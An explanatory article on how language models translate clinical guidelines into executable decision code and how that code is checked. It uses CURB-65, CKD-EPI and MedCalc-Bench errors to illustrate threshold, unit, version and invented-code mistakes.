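# Checking Clinical Decision Code Written by Language Models Before It Is Used

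## How guideline text becomes running code

Clinical decision code is software that uses fixed rules to turn patient data into a recommendation, a score or an alert. Hospitals have run such programs for decades, for example to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Writing them is slow because someone must translate pages of medical prose into exact instructions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft those instructions from the prose. The drafts contain mistakes, and a mistake in a program that runs on every admission can affect many patients, so hospitals need ways to find mistakes before they use the code.

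The source of the code is usually a guideline, a published document recommending what to do for patients with given conditions. For example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England and Wales, advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for anyone aged 60 or over who has lost weight and has at least one of seven other problems, such as nausea or back pain. Most recommendations similarly give some conditions and an action to take if the patient meets them. A doctor can apply this recommendation as written, but a computer cannot, because the text doesn't specify how much weight the patient must have lost, over what period, or where the loss would appear in the record. An executable rule is a recommendation with all such details specified, in a form that a computer can apply to a patient's data without further interpretation.

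### The languages

Arden Syntax, which Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York and IBM developed from 1989, expresses the condition that a patient is 65 or older as `if age >= 65 then conclude true; endif;`. An Arden program holds the logic for a single decision. It runs when an event occurs, such as a new laboratory result, and `conclude true` triggers its action, typically a message to the doctor. The lines that fetch data contain curly braces, which each hospital has to fill with instructions for its own database, so a program from one hospital will not run in another until somebody rewrites that part.

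Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a newer standard language for clinical rules over health records. In CQL, the condition becomes `define "Is 65 or over": AgeInYears() >= 65`. Authors mostly write CQL against FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data, so that the same rule can run at several sites. *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)*, an introduction from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes the line `exists [Condition: "Diabetes"]`, which is true if the record contains a diagnosis of diabetes. "Diabetes" here stands for a value set, the list of standard medical codes that represent one clinical idea. If the list lacks a code that the local clinic uses, the rule misses patients whose diagnosis is recorded only under that code, even if its logic is correct.

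Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic language in which the author states if-then rules and a solver, a program that works out which conclusions satisfy them, derives what follows. The age condition could be `point("age") :- age(X), X >= 65.`, which reads from right to left: if the patient's age is X, and X is at least 65, then the patient gets the point for age. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had a language model write NICE's cancer recommendations in this form. Cut to three of its seven symptoms, the rule for the urgent CT scan looks like this:

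```
consider("CT", "urgent") :- age(X), X >= 60, have("weight loss"),
    1 { have("nausea"); have("back pain"); have("constipation") }.
```

The `1` before the braces means "at least one of". In ASP, `not have("jaundice")` is true whenever the program contains no fact that the patient has jaundice, so a patient whom nobody examined for jaundice counts as a patient without it.

Python, finally, is a general programming language with no built-in medical concepts. The condition is written `if age >= 65: score += 1`, which almost any programmer can read. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,793 Python functions from 841 guideline documents, which gives an idea of the scale now possible.

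### From recommendation to program

Most published pipelines break the job into steps so that a person can inspect each step's output. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language Technical Example* describes four levels: the narrative text, a semi-structured version such as a flowchart or bullet list, a structured version in a formal language, and an executable version that a particular hospital has connected to its own systems. The World Health Organization uses similar levels for its own guidelines and adds a fifth for algorithms that improve with data.

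The model first reads the guideline in pieces and picks out the recommendations that tie an action to a condition. Some recommendations don't have this form. Gupta and colleagues cite a NICE recommendation that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scanner, which is advice to managers and doesn't concern a particular patient. The logic in other guidelines is drawn as a flowchart. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) started from the flowcharts that the British National Health Service (NHS) uses for suspected cancer. A model that can read images turned each chart into a list of boxes and arrows and recorded the colours, because a red box may be the only sign that a step is urgent.

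Vague wording causes trouble at this first step and at every later one. MITRE's worked example begins with adults who had an outpatient visit and have "elevated A1C", a raised result on a blood test for average sugar level. Before coding that, somebody must decide whether a telephone consultation is a visit, what level counts as raised, and whether an old high result still matters after a recent normal one. MITRE's tutorial uses the most recent result, at 6.5% or more. Even after these decisions, the prose and the code can differ. MITRE's shorter introduction describes the same criterion as a result greater than 6.5% but codes it as 6.5% or more, so a patient at exactly 6.5% meets only the coded version.

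Abioye and colleagues had a language model examine every box in five NHS cancer pathways and report any obstacles to coding it. Three versions of the pipeline produced 544 findings in total, of which 431 concerned ambiguity. For example, one pathway uses the phrase "high risk of lung cancer" without giving a threshold. Many of the findings must be repeats, because all three versions read the same five documents. An NHS England team that reviewed the pathways independently listed only 37 issues, four of them under ambiguous content, though it did confirm some of the plain errors, including contradictory thresholds for a bowel cancer test. Guidelines do seem to leave real gaps for the programmer to fill, but these counts are not a reliable measure of how many.

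Next the pipeline names the variables. Gupta and colleagues split this into two steps. The model first lists the clinical items in the text (symptoms, scans, findings), then the relations between them, such as "the patient has this symptom" or "offer this scan". Each name must eventually point to something in a real record, and mistakes in this matching are easy to make and hard to see. A variable called `urea` may pick up a urine result when the rule needs a blood result. A model may also invent a plausible medical code. To prevent this, the PathWISE pipeline uses an approved dictionary. The model must copy the code exactly if the dictionary has an entry, and otherwise leave a marker so that a person can map the concept by hand. Abioye and colleagues found no invented codes among the concepts that the dictionary covered.

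Once the names are in place, the model drafts the logic as rules or as a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a recommendation. The draft can omit a condition, join two conditions with "and" where the guideline has "or", or put an exception in the wrong place. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the trees that a model had drafted from guidelines on headache, back pain and prostate cancer. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, for example when a diagnosis needs two out of three. It also handled durations less reliably than symptoms, and could omit "for more than six weeks" from a condition that depended on it.

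Next, a compiler translates the draft into a form the machine can run and rejects anything ill-formed. For CQL, the result is a format called ELM. Many pipelines feed the compiler's error messages back to the model and let it try again. This works well for getting code to compile, and all 15 CQL files in the PathWISE study did so within two rounds. But in the best of the three versions, only 89 of 182 boxes (48.9%) had passed the earlier audit of whether a rule could express them without guesswork. Where the audit found that a box could not become code at all, the pipeline wrote the value `false`, which compiles but means that the criterion never applies to anyone.

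Guindani, Camilli and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Agentic Generation of Structured Clinical Specifications for Digital Healthcare Services*. A model wrote treatment procedures as trees, and 97.5% had correct syntax, but the clinical success rate, measured against procedures written by people, was 62.5%. A compiler cannot detect a wrong threshold because it has no access to the guideline.

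The last step is to run the program, which requires somebody to connect it to the hospital's records, match local codes to the standard ones, and decide what the doctor will see and when. Abioye and colleagues tested their code on 25 invented patient records. It sent 18 down the expected pathway, and for the other seven it returned a card asking a clinician to settle the criteria it could not. Real records are messier, with missing values and entries under the wrong code, which can make even a correct rule give wrong answers.

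### Writing the rules once or deciding each case

Another way to use a language model with a guideline is to have it decide about each patient as the patient arrives. In CPGPrompt, a model drafts the decision tree in advance, and then a model, rather than a fixed program, applies the tree to each patient. It reads the clinical note and answers the tree's questions one at a time ("Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?"), and the answers determine the path through the tree.

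Such a system is flexible because it can work from a doctor's free text. It can recognise a thunderclap headache from a description of the worst pain of someone's life, while fixed code can't use that description until a person or another program has turned it into a value. The drawback is that the system has to make a new interpretation for every patient. Deng and colleagues ran 323 invented cases through their system five times. It never missed a patient who needed a referral, but it was much weaker at choosing the right pathway. In the headache cases, it often treated a note that the patient "denies" a symptom as grounds for caution and referred the patient anyway.

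Once written, a program always gives the same answer for the same input. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a hybrid system in which a model reads the patient's record and fixed rules choose the treatment path. A clinician can also read the program before it is used on patients, and a tester can run it on ten thousand cases. The hospital will then run the same program they checked.

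The drawback is that any error in the code repeats for every matching patient. If the code has `age > 65` where the guideline has "65 or over", every 65-year-old loses a point until somebody notices. The headache results give little support to the idea that a model deciding case by case would scatter its errors. The share of its referrals that were correct was 82% in all five runs, with no variation to two decimal places, which suggests that it over-referred at much the same rate each time. A faulty line of code can be corrected in one place, whereas a model's tendency to read notes cautiously has no equivalent line to correct. The case for generated code rests largely on this difference, and it depends on somebody finding the faulty line.

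### A small example: CURB-65

CURB-65 is a score for the severity of community-acquired pneumonia, which is pneumonia caught outside hospital. Researchers published it in 2003, using data on 1,068 adults admitted to hospitals in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the Netherlands, 9% of whom died within 30 days. It is still used and studied. *Comparison of CURB-65 and qSOFA scores in predicting outcomes in community-acquired pneumonia* (2026) found that it predicted death and length of stay better than qSOFA, another bedside score.

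A patient gets one point for each of five things: new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. Low blood pressure means a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90 mm Hg or a diastolic pressure (the lower) of 60 or less. With 0 or 1 point the risk of death is under 2%, and the patient may be suitable for treatment at home. With 2 points it is about 9%, and doctors should consider treatment under hospital supervision. With 3 or more it is above 19%, and the patient should be in hospital, with intensive care a possibility at the highest scores. In Python:

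```python
def curb65(confusion, urea, resp_rate, sys_bp, dia_bp, age):
    score = 0
    if confusion: score += 1                     # True or False
    if urea > 7: score += 1                      # mmol/L
    if resp_rate >= 30: score += 1               # breaths per minute
    if sys_bp < 90 or dia_bp <= 60: score += 1   # mm Hg
    if age >= 65: score += 1                     # years
    if score >= 3: return score, "treat in hospital as severe"
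    if score == 2: return score, "consider hospital-supervised treatment"
    return score, "may be suitable for home treatment"
```

The rule is short, but most of the errors above can occur in it. Two of its comparison signs are strict and three include the boundary, and people copying it get them wrong. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's reference card, *CURB-65 Pneumonia Predictive Tool*, gives the systolic limit as "≤90" instead of "<90". It also pairs every score of 3 or more with intensive care, which goes further than the original. *The CURB-65 score* (Cheung, 2014), a summary for busy doctors, drops all three "or equal" signs, giving the limits as a respiratory rate above 30, a diastolic pressure below 60 and an age above 65. Under the original rule, a clear-headed patient of exactly 65 with normal urea, 30 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 110/60 scores 3, which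 means hospital admission. Under Cheung's version the same patient scores 0 and may go home, so a model could copy the summary exactly and still produce incorrect code.

Code can omit a condition from a guideline and still score almost every patient correctly. Of the 821 patients whose data the researchers used to build the score, 29 had a systolic pressure below 90, and 28 of those also had a low diastolic pressure. Code that omitted the systolic condition would have scored only one of the 821 patients incorrectly.

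The inputs matter as much as the logic. The researchers used two definitions of confusion, a score of 8 or less on a short mental test in two countries and disorientation in the third, and the function accepts a True or False based on either. American laboratories usually report urea as urea nitrogen in mg/dL. The threshold on that scale is about 20, so a normal American result of 14, entered without conversion, would earn a point. The function also handles missing data inconsistently. If the urea value is empty (`None` in Python), the program stops with an error, but if the confusion value is empty, it continues as though the patient were not confused.

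No single kind of check would find all of these faults, and each answers a different question about the code.

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Static check (examining the code without running a patient through it) | Is the code well formed, and does every route through it end in an answer? |
| Solver check | Is there any combination of values for which two rules conflict or no rule applies? |
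| Tests against annotated cases (patient records with the expected answer attached) | Does the code return the expected answer for these patients? |
| Test cases designed to expose errors | Does the answer change exactly where it should, such as at age 65? |
| Review by clinicians | Does the code match what the guideline means, and does it make medical sense? |
| Review by a second model | Does another reading of the guideline turn up a difference? |
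| Silent running (live data, with the output hidden from the treating clinicians) | Does the code behave properly on this hospital's own records? |

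## What counts as a correct translation

A check on generated code can compare it with the text of the guideline, the decisions clinicians make, or the health of the patients afterwards. Code that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another, and published evaluations don't always distinguish between them.

### Fidelity, practice and benefit

The usual word for agreement with the text is fidelity. *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge* (Scott, Heigl and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make NICE's type 2 diabetes guideline computable. It defines fidelity as whether a product represents the guideline correctly, without omissions or unexplained additions. It also lists two related qualities, traceability and consistency. Traceability is the ability to show which part of the text each piece of the product comes from, and where each part of the text went.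 Consistency means that a supplier translates all its guidelines in the same way, and that its logic doesn't clash dangerously with other products.

Code that faithfully translates a guideline can disagree with clinicians who don't follow that guideline. Scott and colleagues note that from 2019 the European Society of Cardiology recommended SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, for patients at high risk of heart disease, but NICE did not do so until 2022. In 2020, a faithful translation of NICE would not have suggested a drug that a cardiologist following the European advice prescribed routinely, and a program that did suggest it would have mistranslated NICE.

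Code can also be a faithful translation and still be bad for the patient. Suppose a 40-year-old with pneumonia is alert, has normal urea and blood pressure, and takes 28 breaths a minute, but has dangerously low blood oxygen. CURB-65 does not include oxygen, so a faithful program returns 0 and the message that the patient may be suitable for home treatment. *CURB-65 Score for Pneumonia Severity*, on the medical calculator website MDCalc, advises clinicians to override low scores readily in patients with low oxygen or without reliable support at home. Conversely, an unfaithful program might do some good. The researchers who built CURB-65 found that low levels of albumin, a blood protein, multiplied the odds of death by 4.7, compared with 3.5 for being 65 or over. They left albumin out because many hospitals could not get the result quickly. A program that added a point for low albumin might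 sort patients by risk better, but it would no longer compute CURB-65.

Agreement with clinicians doesn't guarantee benefit either. In the 1980s many doctors gave flecainide or encainide to patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because these were a sign of danger. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on these drugs died more often than patients on placebo. A program that followed common practice would have led to deaths that withholding the drugs would have prevented.

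Evaluations sometimes mix these standards. Gupta and colleagues asked three clinicians to compare each generated rule with its NICE recommendation and put it into one of five categories, including one for incomplete translations that were "still clinically effective". A rule in that category failed on fidelity but received credit for its likely effect on patients, which the study didn't measure. Measuring that effect requires data on what happened to patients. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) used Stanford's medical records to examine how the accuracy of three established scores affected patients' later health. Most checks before deployment test fidelity, because the guideline text is available before the code is used on patients.

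### The urea threshold

Fidelity can be hard to judge even for a single number. The CURB-65 urea limit of 7 mmol/L is about 20 mg/dL on the American urea nitrogen scale, but the exact figure matters for results near the limit. Each urea molecule contains two nitrogen atoms with a combined atomic weight of 28, so 1 mmol/L of urea contains 28 mg of nitrogen per litre, or 2.8 mg/dL. The limit is therefore 7 × 2.8 = 19.6 mg/dL.

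Two rounded versions of the limit are in use. MDCalc and the documentation for *curb65_pneumonia_severity*, a function in the statistics language R, give it as above 19 mg/dL. *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio* (2025) gives it as above 20 mg/dL. The two versions classify patients near the limit as follows.

| Urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | Urea (mmol/L) | Original: above 7 mmol/L | Above 19 mg/dL | Above 20 mg/dL |
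|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.79 | no point | no point | no point |
| 19.3 | 6.89 | no point | **point** | no point |
| 19.6 | 7.00 | no point | **point** | no point |
| 19.8 | 7.07 | point | point | **no point** |
| 20 | 7.14 | point | point | **no point** |
| 21 | 7.50 | point | point | point |

The entries in bold differ from the original. If the laboratory reports whole numbers, as American laboratories usually do, only the rows for 19, 20 and 21 can occur. In that case "above 19" always matches the original, and "above 20" is wrong for every patient at exactly 20. (A reported 20 may be a rounded 19.55, which is just under the limit, but no rule can detect that from the rounded figure.) If the laboratory reports one decimal place, "above 19" wrongly gives a point from 19.1 to 19.6, and "above 20" wrongly omits one from 19.7 to 20.0. Decimals can also appear at a hospital that normally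 uses whole numbers when a result from elsewhere is converted from mmol/L. For example, 6.9 mmol/L converts to 19.3 mg/dL.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) audited the 55 calculators behind MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions for testing language models, and reported fixing over 20 errors. One fix raises the CURB-65 limit from above 19 to above 20. The paper gives no reason for this change. It names original publications, MDCalc and clinical guidelines as its reference sources, but the limit in the original publication converts to 19.6 and MDCalc uses 19. The paper announces a release of the corrected code but does not link to it, so readers cannot check whether the new function rounds or converts its input first.

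As written, the correction is wrong. It introduces an error when urea nitrogen is reported in whole numbers. A 70-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 20 and no other features scores 2 under the original rule, and doctors should consider treatment under hospital supervision. Under the corrected limit, the same patient scores 1 and may go home. With decimals, both limits give some wrong scores. The new limit does so over a slightly narrower range, but all its errors make patients look less ill. MedCalc-Bench requires an exact match for scores of this kind, so a model that applied the original rule correctly to the 70-year-old would be marked wrong.

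The simplest faithful limit is "above 19.6", or "20 or more" for whole numbers. In Python, `19.6 / 2.8` comes out as 7.000000000000001, so code that divides first and tests for more than 7 wrongly gives a point to a patient exactly at the limit. Confusing urea with urea nitrogen can cause a larger error. Mediscuss' online calculator, *CURB-65 and CRB-65 Pneumonia Severity*, uses 42 mg/dL, which is correct for the weight of the whole urea molecule. Copying 42 into a program that receives urea nitrogen would wrongly deny the point to every patient between 19.6 and 42.

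### What guidelines leave open

Anyone can work out the right answer for the urea limit, but much guideline wording has no such answer. Scott and colleagues sorted the terms in the diabetes guideline into those that software could handle, those that needed a clinician's input, and those for which the guideline gave too little information. They put "stable" and "unstable" diabetes in the first group because known blood test values define them. They put advice to investigate "unexplained discrepancies" between HbA1c (the A1C test) and other glucose measurements in the last. They also concluded that NICE's flowchart for choosing diabetes drugs reflected how clinicians think more than a strict logical process.

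Common words cause the same trouble. NICE uses "offer" for its stronger recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones. A programmer who codes "consider an urgent CT scan" has to choose between an alert that interrupts the doctor and a line in a list of suggestions. The programmer also has to turn "recent" into a number of days. Scott and colleagues' draft logic recommends metformin, a common first drug for diabetes, if the latest and previous HbA1c results are both above 6.5%, but sets no limit on the time between them. Another row applies to an HbA1c above 11.0 mmol/L, but mmol/L is a unit for blood glucose, not HbA1c, so a programmer would have to guess what the team meant.

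"Severe" can have two meanings within one paper. *Six underlying health conditions strongly influence mortality based on pneumonia severity* (2018), a Japanese study, defines severe pneumonia as a CURB-65 score of 3 or more. For another analysis, it drops the point for age and counts a score of 2 or more as severe. A 50-year-old with a urea of 8 mmol/L and 32 breaths a minute scores 2 on both scales, and so has severe pneumonia only by the second definition. *Impact of pneumococcal urinary antigen testing on clinical outcomes* (2025) calls every CURB-65 score from 0 to 2 mild, although the researchers who developed the score put 2 in an intermediate group.

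Guidelines also rarely specify what to do when a result is missing. Without a urea result, a program could stop, count the urea as normal, or switch to CRB-65, a version without urea that the original researchers also tested. Mediscuss switches to CRB-65, which has its own bands, in which a score of 1 is already a reason to consider sending the patient to hospital. A 70-year-old with no other features gets 1 point either way, but the program that assumes normal urea suggests home treatment, while the one that switches suggests considering a hospital referral.

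Many formulas exist in several versions. CKD-EPI estimates how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, and its authors revised it in 2021. For a man with creatinine (Cr) above 0.9 mg/dL, the two versions are:

```
2009:  141 × (Cr / 0.9)^-1.209 × 0.993^age     (× 1.159 if Black)
2021:  142 × (Cr / 0.9)^-1.200 × 0.9938^age
```

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 who is not Black, the 2009 version of CKD-EPI gives 59 and the 2021 version gives 63. A result that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so the choice of version can decide whether he is diagnosed with it. For a Black man with the same results, the figures are 69 and 63. A guideline that names CKD-EPI without specifying the version doesn't settle which one is correct.

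The same problem affects MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that helps rank patients for transplants. MELD 3.0 includes sex and albumin, which earlier versions did not. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na, an earlier version, with MELD 3.0 and listed the change among logic and formula errors. Using MELD-Na was an error only if the task called for MELD 3.0. If a guideline specifies MELD-Na, code that computes MELD-Na is correct, and switching it to MELD 3.0 without updating the guideline would make the code unfaithful to the guideline.

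Definitions of disease also vary between hospitals. Under an older definition, a patient with an infection, a fever and a fast pulse had sepsis. The definition published by an international panel in 2016 requires signs of organ damage. Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeClinic* that grading answers against one fixed definition is misleading when institutions differ. In their system, a model writes a Python function from guideline text, and a second model tests it on labelled cases from the local records. If the function gets 90% or fewer right, the first model revises it.

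This defines a correct translation by example, but it also makes the labels the standard in place of the guideline text. In the experiment, a model wrote the guideline text by summarising published research, while the labels came from existing database queries. Where the text and the queries conflict, the revisions push the code towards the queries. If a query contains a mistake, repeating that mistake can raise the function's score.

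### Whether verification has to wait

These gaps support the strong claim that nobody can verify clinical code until someone with the authority to do so decides how to read the guideline where it is ambiguous. Verification means showing that the code returns the required answer for every patient it will run on. To test fidelity, that answer has to come from the guideline. But for some patients the guideline allows more than one answer, as it does for the 60-year-old man if it doesn't name a version of CKD-EPI, so the code has no single required answer to match. A tester who marks the code right or wrong for him must choose a reading that the text doesn't supply, and the mark only shows whether the code agrees with the tester.

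The argument is sound, but it applies only to the claim that the code is correct for every patient. Code that tests for `age > 65` is wrong under any reading of CURB-65, and a tester can prove it without knowing what the hospital will decide about missing urea results. Testers can therefore find errors in the parts of a rule that are clear, even when unresolved questions about other parts prevent anyone from certifying that all of the code is correct.

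The answer may also exist but be unpublished. Guideline committees often draw up algorithms while they work and don't always release them. A programmer could then ask the committee, but that still means getting someone to settle how the guideline should be read.

A stronger reply is that a check could accept a range of readings and pass any code whose answers fall within it. Some variation is harmless. Gupta and colleagues point out that a recommendation can have several valid encodings in ASP, and if they all give the same answer for every patient, nobody needs to choose between them. Similarly, "above 19" and "above 19.6" are interchangeable at a hospital that receives only whole numbers. For calculators that return a quantity, MedCalc-Bench accepts answers within 5% of the expected one.

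The reply runs into difficulty when the readings lead to different actions. A band of 5% around a kidney result of 60 runs from 57 to 63, and the diagnosis can change inside it. A program can also borrow from several readings at once. Suppose it displays a CURB-65 score using "above 19" but sends admission alerts from a second copy of the rule that uses "above 20". For the 70-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 20, the screen shows 2 while the alert uses 1. Each answer has a published limit behind it, but no single limit produces both. To exclude such programs, the check must require one acceptable reading *r* that matches the code for all patients *p*:

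```
there is an r such that, for every p, code(p) = r(p)
```

The inconsistent program would pass the weaker test, which requires only that each patient's result fit some acceptable reading, even if the reading differs between patients. Even under the stronger test, two hospitals can send the same patient to different places, which is inconsistent in Scott and colleagues' sense.

Somebody also has to decide which versions belong in the range. If every published version counts, the 2025 paper that gives "above 20" also adds the same three altered limits as Cheung's summary, and a check against the range would accept the copying errors it is meant to find. A range is more useful for deciding which readings need attention. Comparing several independent formalizations of the same text can show where the readings differ, and a hospital can run its past records under each reading and settle only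 those that change an answer for patients like its own. Rare patients may be missing from those records, though, so a choice that made no difference to past patients can still affect a later one.

### Who makes the choice

The four levels that lead from narrative text to running software come from a 2011 framework by Boxwala and colleagues. *Data in Diabetic Foot Care* lists a different author for each level. A guideline developer writes the narrative, a clinical expert organises it, a knowledge engineer turns it into precise logic, and an implementer makes it run at a particular site. If the developer leaves a word vague and the clinical expert keeps it, the engineer or the implementer has to decide what it means. *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, from HL7, which maintains the FHIR data format, places the mapping to local terms and some interpretation at the last level. When a language model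 goes from narrative to code in one step, it does all four jobs, and its interpretations of vague words can enter the program without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

The best time to settle a reading is while the committee is still writing. *Development of computable guidelines* (2025), a checklist for guideline groups, recommends including specialists in health data and drafting the computable version alongside the prose, because work on each can improve the other. For guidelines already in print, the hospital has to make the choices itself. Traceability then requires a record of each choice and the reason for it, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate reading from an error. For CURB-65, the record might begin like this:

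| Open point | Possible reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Urea reported as nitrogen in mg/dL | Give a point above 19.6 | Converts 7 mmol/L without rounding |
| No urea result | Use CRB-65 with its own bands, and label it as such | The original researchers tested this version |
| Meaning of "confusion" | A mental test score of 8 or less | The definition used for the British and New Zealand patients |
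| Several results on record | Use those from the first assessment in hospital | The original score used information from that point |

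## The errors found in clinical code

Once a hospital has decided how to read a guideline, any difference between that reading and the code is an error. Some errors stop the program, so somebody notices them, but others let it run and return a believable wrong answer, which can go unnoticed for years. The same mistake can have either effect, depending on how the programmer wrote the line around it.

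Krohn-Grimberghe found such a slip in the MedCalc-Bench code for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for long-term illnesses to estimate a patient's chance of living another ten years. The code looked for a field named `liver_diease`, but the patient data used the correct spelling, `liver_disease`. The program therefore treated every patient as having no liver disease, and those who did have it scored too low. Moderate or severe liver disease should add 3 points, so for a patient under 50 with no other illness, the error lowers the score from 3 to 0 and raises the estimated chance of surviving ten years from 77% to 98%.

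In Python, a misspelled field name can either stop the program or pass unnoticed. Here are two ways to read confusion from a patient record in CURB-65, both with the same typing error:

```python
if patient["confuson"]: score += 1       # stops: no such field
if patient.get("confuson"): score += 1   # runs: nobody is ever confused
```

The version with square brackets fails on the first patient, so a programmer would find the mistake within minutes. `get` instead returns an empty value, which Python treats as False, so a confused 80-year-old with no other features scores 1 instead of 2 and may go home. Programmers often choose `get` on purpose because real records have gaps, and a program that stops at every gap is of little use.

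### Kinds of error

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of mistakes in generated code, separates errors from hallucinations. An error is a defect in a program whose parts all exist, such as `age > 65` in place of `age >= 65`. A hallucination involves something that doesn't exist or cannot be true, such as a made-up medical code. The two need different repairs. Anyone with the guideline can correct the comparison sign, but a made-up medical code has no correct version to restore, so someone has to work out which condition it was meant to represent.

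When code omits a qualifier from a rule, the rule applies to patients it should exclude. In *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development*, Kramer, Mathur and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of facts about hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid) to turn into a program. According to the list, some patients need a test with radioactive iodine, but pregnant or breastfeeding patients should have an ultrasound instead. The model's first draft left out this exception. That program only simulates patients, but clinical decision code with the same omission would recommend radioactive iodine during pregnancy.

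When code omits a branch, some patients can get the wrong result. One MedCalc-Bench calculator covers SIRS, the checklist behind the older definition of sepsis. A patient meets its white cell criterion with a high count, a low count, or more than 10% immature cells. The code lacked the last option, so it could miss sepsis in a patient whose total count was normal. In the CQL that Abioye and colleagues generated, a patient follows a path through the flowchart only if every box along it is true, so a box that the pipeline filled with `false` blocks every path through it. Their system lists such boxes for a clinician to review. Without that list, patients who belonged on those paths would never get the recommendation at the end.

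A wrong threshold or boundary affects only patients near the limit. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 write 30 database queries to find patients with one of five conditions, and two specialists marked the results. For one stage of acute kidney injury, the specification required creatinine above three times its usual level. Claude's query used three times or more, so it put patients whose creatinine had exactly tripled in the wrong stage. Similarly, a MedCalc-Bench score for bleeding in the upper gut gave patients with a urea nitrogen of exactly 70 4 points instead of 6, which made them look less ill.

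A wrong coefficient or unit can affect every patient. Another MedCalc-Bench calculator converts opioid doses to the equivalent dose of morphine. It multiplied the strength of a fentanyl skin patch by 0.13 instead of the 2.4 in the 2022 guideline from the CDC, the American public health agency. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour is equivalent to 60 mg of morphine a day, which is above the 50 mg at which the CDC advises doctors to reassess the risks. The wrong factor gives about 3 mg, so a doctor could mistake a substantial dose for a negligible one. The code for the 2021 CKD-EPI kidney formula used the women's constant, 0.7, for men, who need 0.9. As a result, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 gets a result of 47 instead of 63 and appears to have kidney disease.

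Code can also get the timing of events wrong. In a query about heart attacks and similar events, Claude used the absolute difference between two dates where the specification called for a period counted from a particular event. An absolute difference ignores which date came first, so the query can count a heart attack that happened before treatment as one that happened after. For autoimmune disease, o3 accepted a single diagnosis or laboratory result where the specification required repeated diagnoses over time, so a disease that a doctor only briefly suspected would count as established.

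Invented content is a condition that the source doesn't contain. Claude added a creatinine limit of 30 to one of the kidney queries. Yan and colleagues don't give the unit, which determines the limit's effect. Almost all real results are below 30 in mg/dL but above 30 in µmol/L, so a query that kept only results below the limit would lose few patients with the first unit and nearly all of them with the second. In another query Claude listed made-up autoimmune conditions and omitted many of the real ones.

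All 30 queries ran after minor fixes, so running them was not enough to expose these faults. Both models did much worse when they had only a diagram to work from, and did best on the condition whose source document already set out the logic almost as a program.

### Invented and outdated medical codes

Language models sometimes invent medical codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and two Claude models to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical terms. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the current American edition. Abbreviations for blood tests caused the most trouble. GPT-5.2 once labelled MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, with a code for tumour size from a different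 list.

A rule with an invented medical code usually runs without an error but matches no patients. If the code stands for the condition that triggers a recommendation, patients with that condition don't get the recommendation. If it stands for an exception, such as an allergy, the exception never applies, and the program recommends a drug to patients who should not have it.

Most of these invented codes are easy to catch. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which a computer can calculate from the other digits, and in most of the experiments over 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. When the models could choose from a list of real codes, GPT-5.2 invented none and the two Claude models invented one each.

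Outdated codes are harder to catch because they are correctly formatted. About 4% of the distinct codes that the models produced from memory had been retired. A rule that checks only for a retired code can find patients with older records but miss everyone whose doctor recorded the diagnosis under the replacement code.

A current code can also be the wrong one. When Born and colleagues marked the phrases for the models, the real codes the models returned matched the reference answer only 35% to 52% of the time. These figures may understate the models' accuracy, because the researchers work for a company that sells a competing product and used its software to produce many of the reference answers. The figures for invented codes are more reliable, because whether a code exists doesn't depend on those answers. However, the models were labelling notes, whereas a model that writes a rule has fewer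 codes to supply and more time to look them up.

### Errors in published calculators

The MedCalc-Bench errors above come from Krohn-Grimberghe's 2026 audit. The 55 calculators in *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) range from body mass index, which needs three inputs, to a stroke risk score that needs ten. Krohn-Grimberghe checked each calculator's code against its published source and wrote a set of tests for it. The audit combined automated tests, manual review and analysis by three language models.

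| Category | Errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and formulas | 9 | Wrong constant for men in CKD-EPI; missing white cell criterion in SIRS; multiplying instead of dividing to convert a unit in a measure of insulin resistance |
| Running and implementation | 5 | `liver_diease`; a similar misspelling, `ischemetic`, in a heart risk score; broken file paths for CURB-65 and another calculator |
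| Thresholds and boundaries | 3 | Wrong points for a urea nitrogen of exactly 70 in the bleeding score |
| Precision and rounding | 3 | Rounding too early when converting steroid doses |

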